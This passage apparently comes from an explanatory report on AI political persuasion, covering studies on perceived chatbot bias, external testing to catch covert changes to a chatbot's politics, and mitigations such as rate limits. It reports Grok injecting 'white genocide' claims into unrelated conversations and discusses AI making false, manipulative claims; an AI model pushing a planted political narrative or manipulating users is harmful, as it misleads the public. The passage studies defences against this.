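Warnings about bias seem to work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 paper by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. But ChatGPT was arguing against misconceptions about economics in that experiment, so distrust also made people less likely to correct their mistakes. A politician who disliked a chatbot's accurate answers could call it biased to make them less persuasive. Velez and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Reed Orchinik and David Rand in which a brief lesson about AI helped protect people against political persuasion.

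Outside testers could catch a company that secretly changed its chatbot's politics, because the change has to show in what the chatbot writes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball, and users quickly noticed. To detect a subtler change, testers would have to ask the chatbot the same questions regularly. This would work less well on AI companions that adapt to each user, and it can't cover open-weight models that people run privately.

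Limiting the use of personal data in political messages would protect privacy, but present evidence suggests it would hardly make AI less persuasive. Social networks could do more by limiting how fast automated accounts reply and how much they write. Holding AI to human speed and length cut its effect by 4.2 points in the 2026 experiments, about ten times as much as tailoring added in the 2025 experiments. Developers could also train models to make fewer false claims, which would make AI less manipulative but not much less persuasive, since true claims also persuade people.
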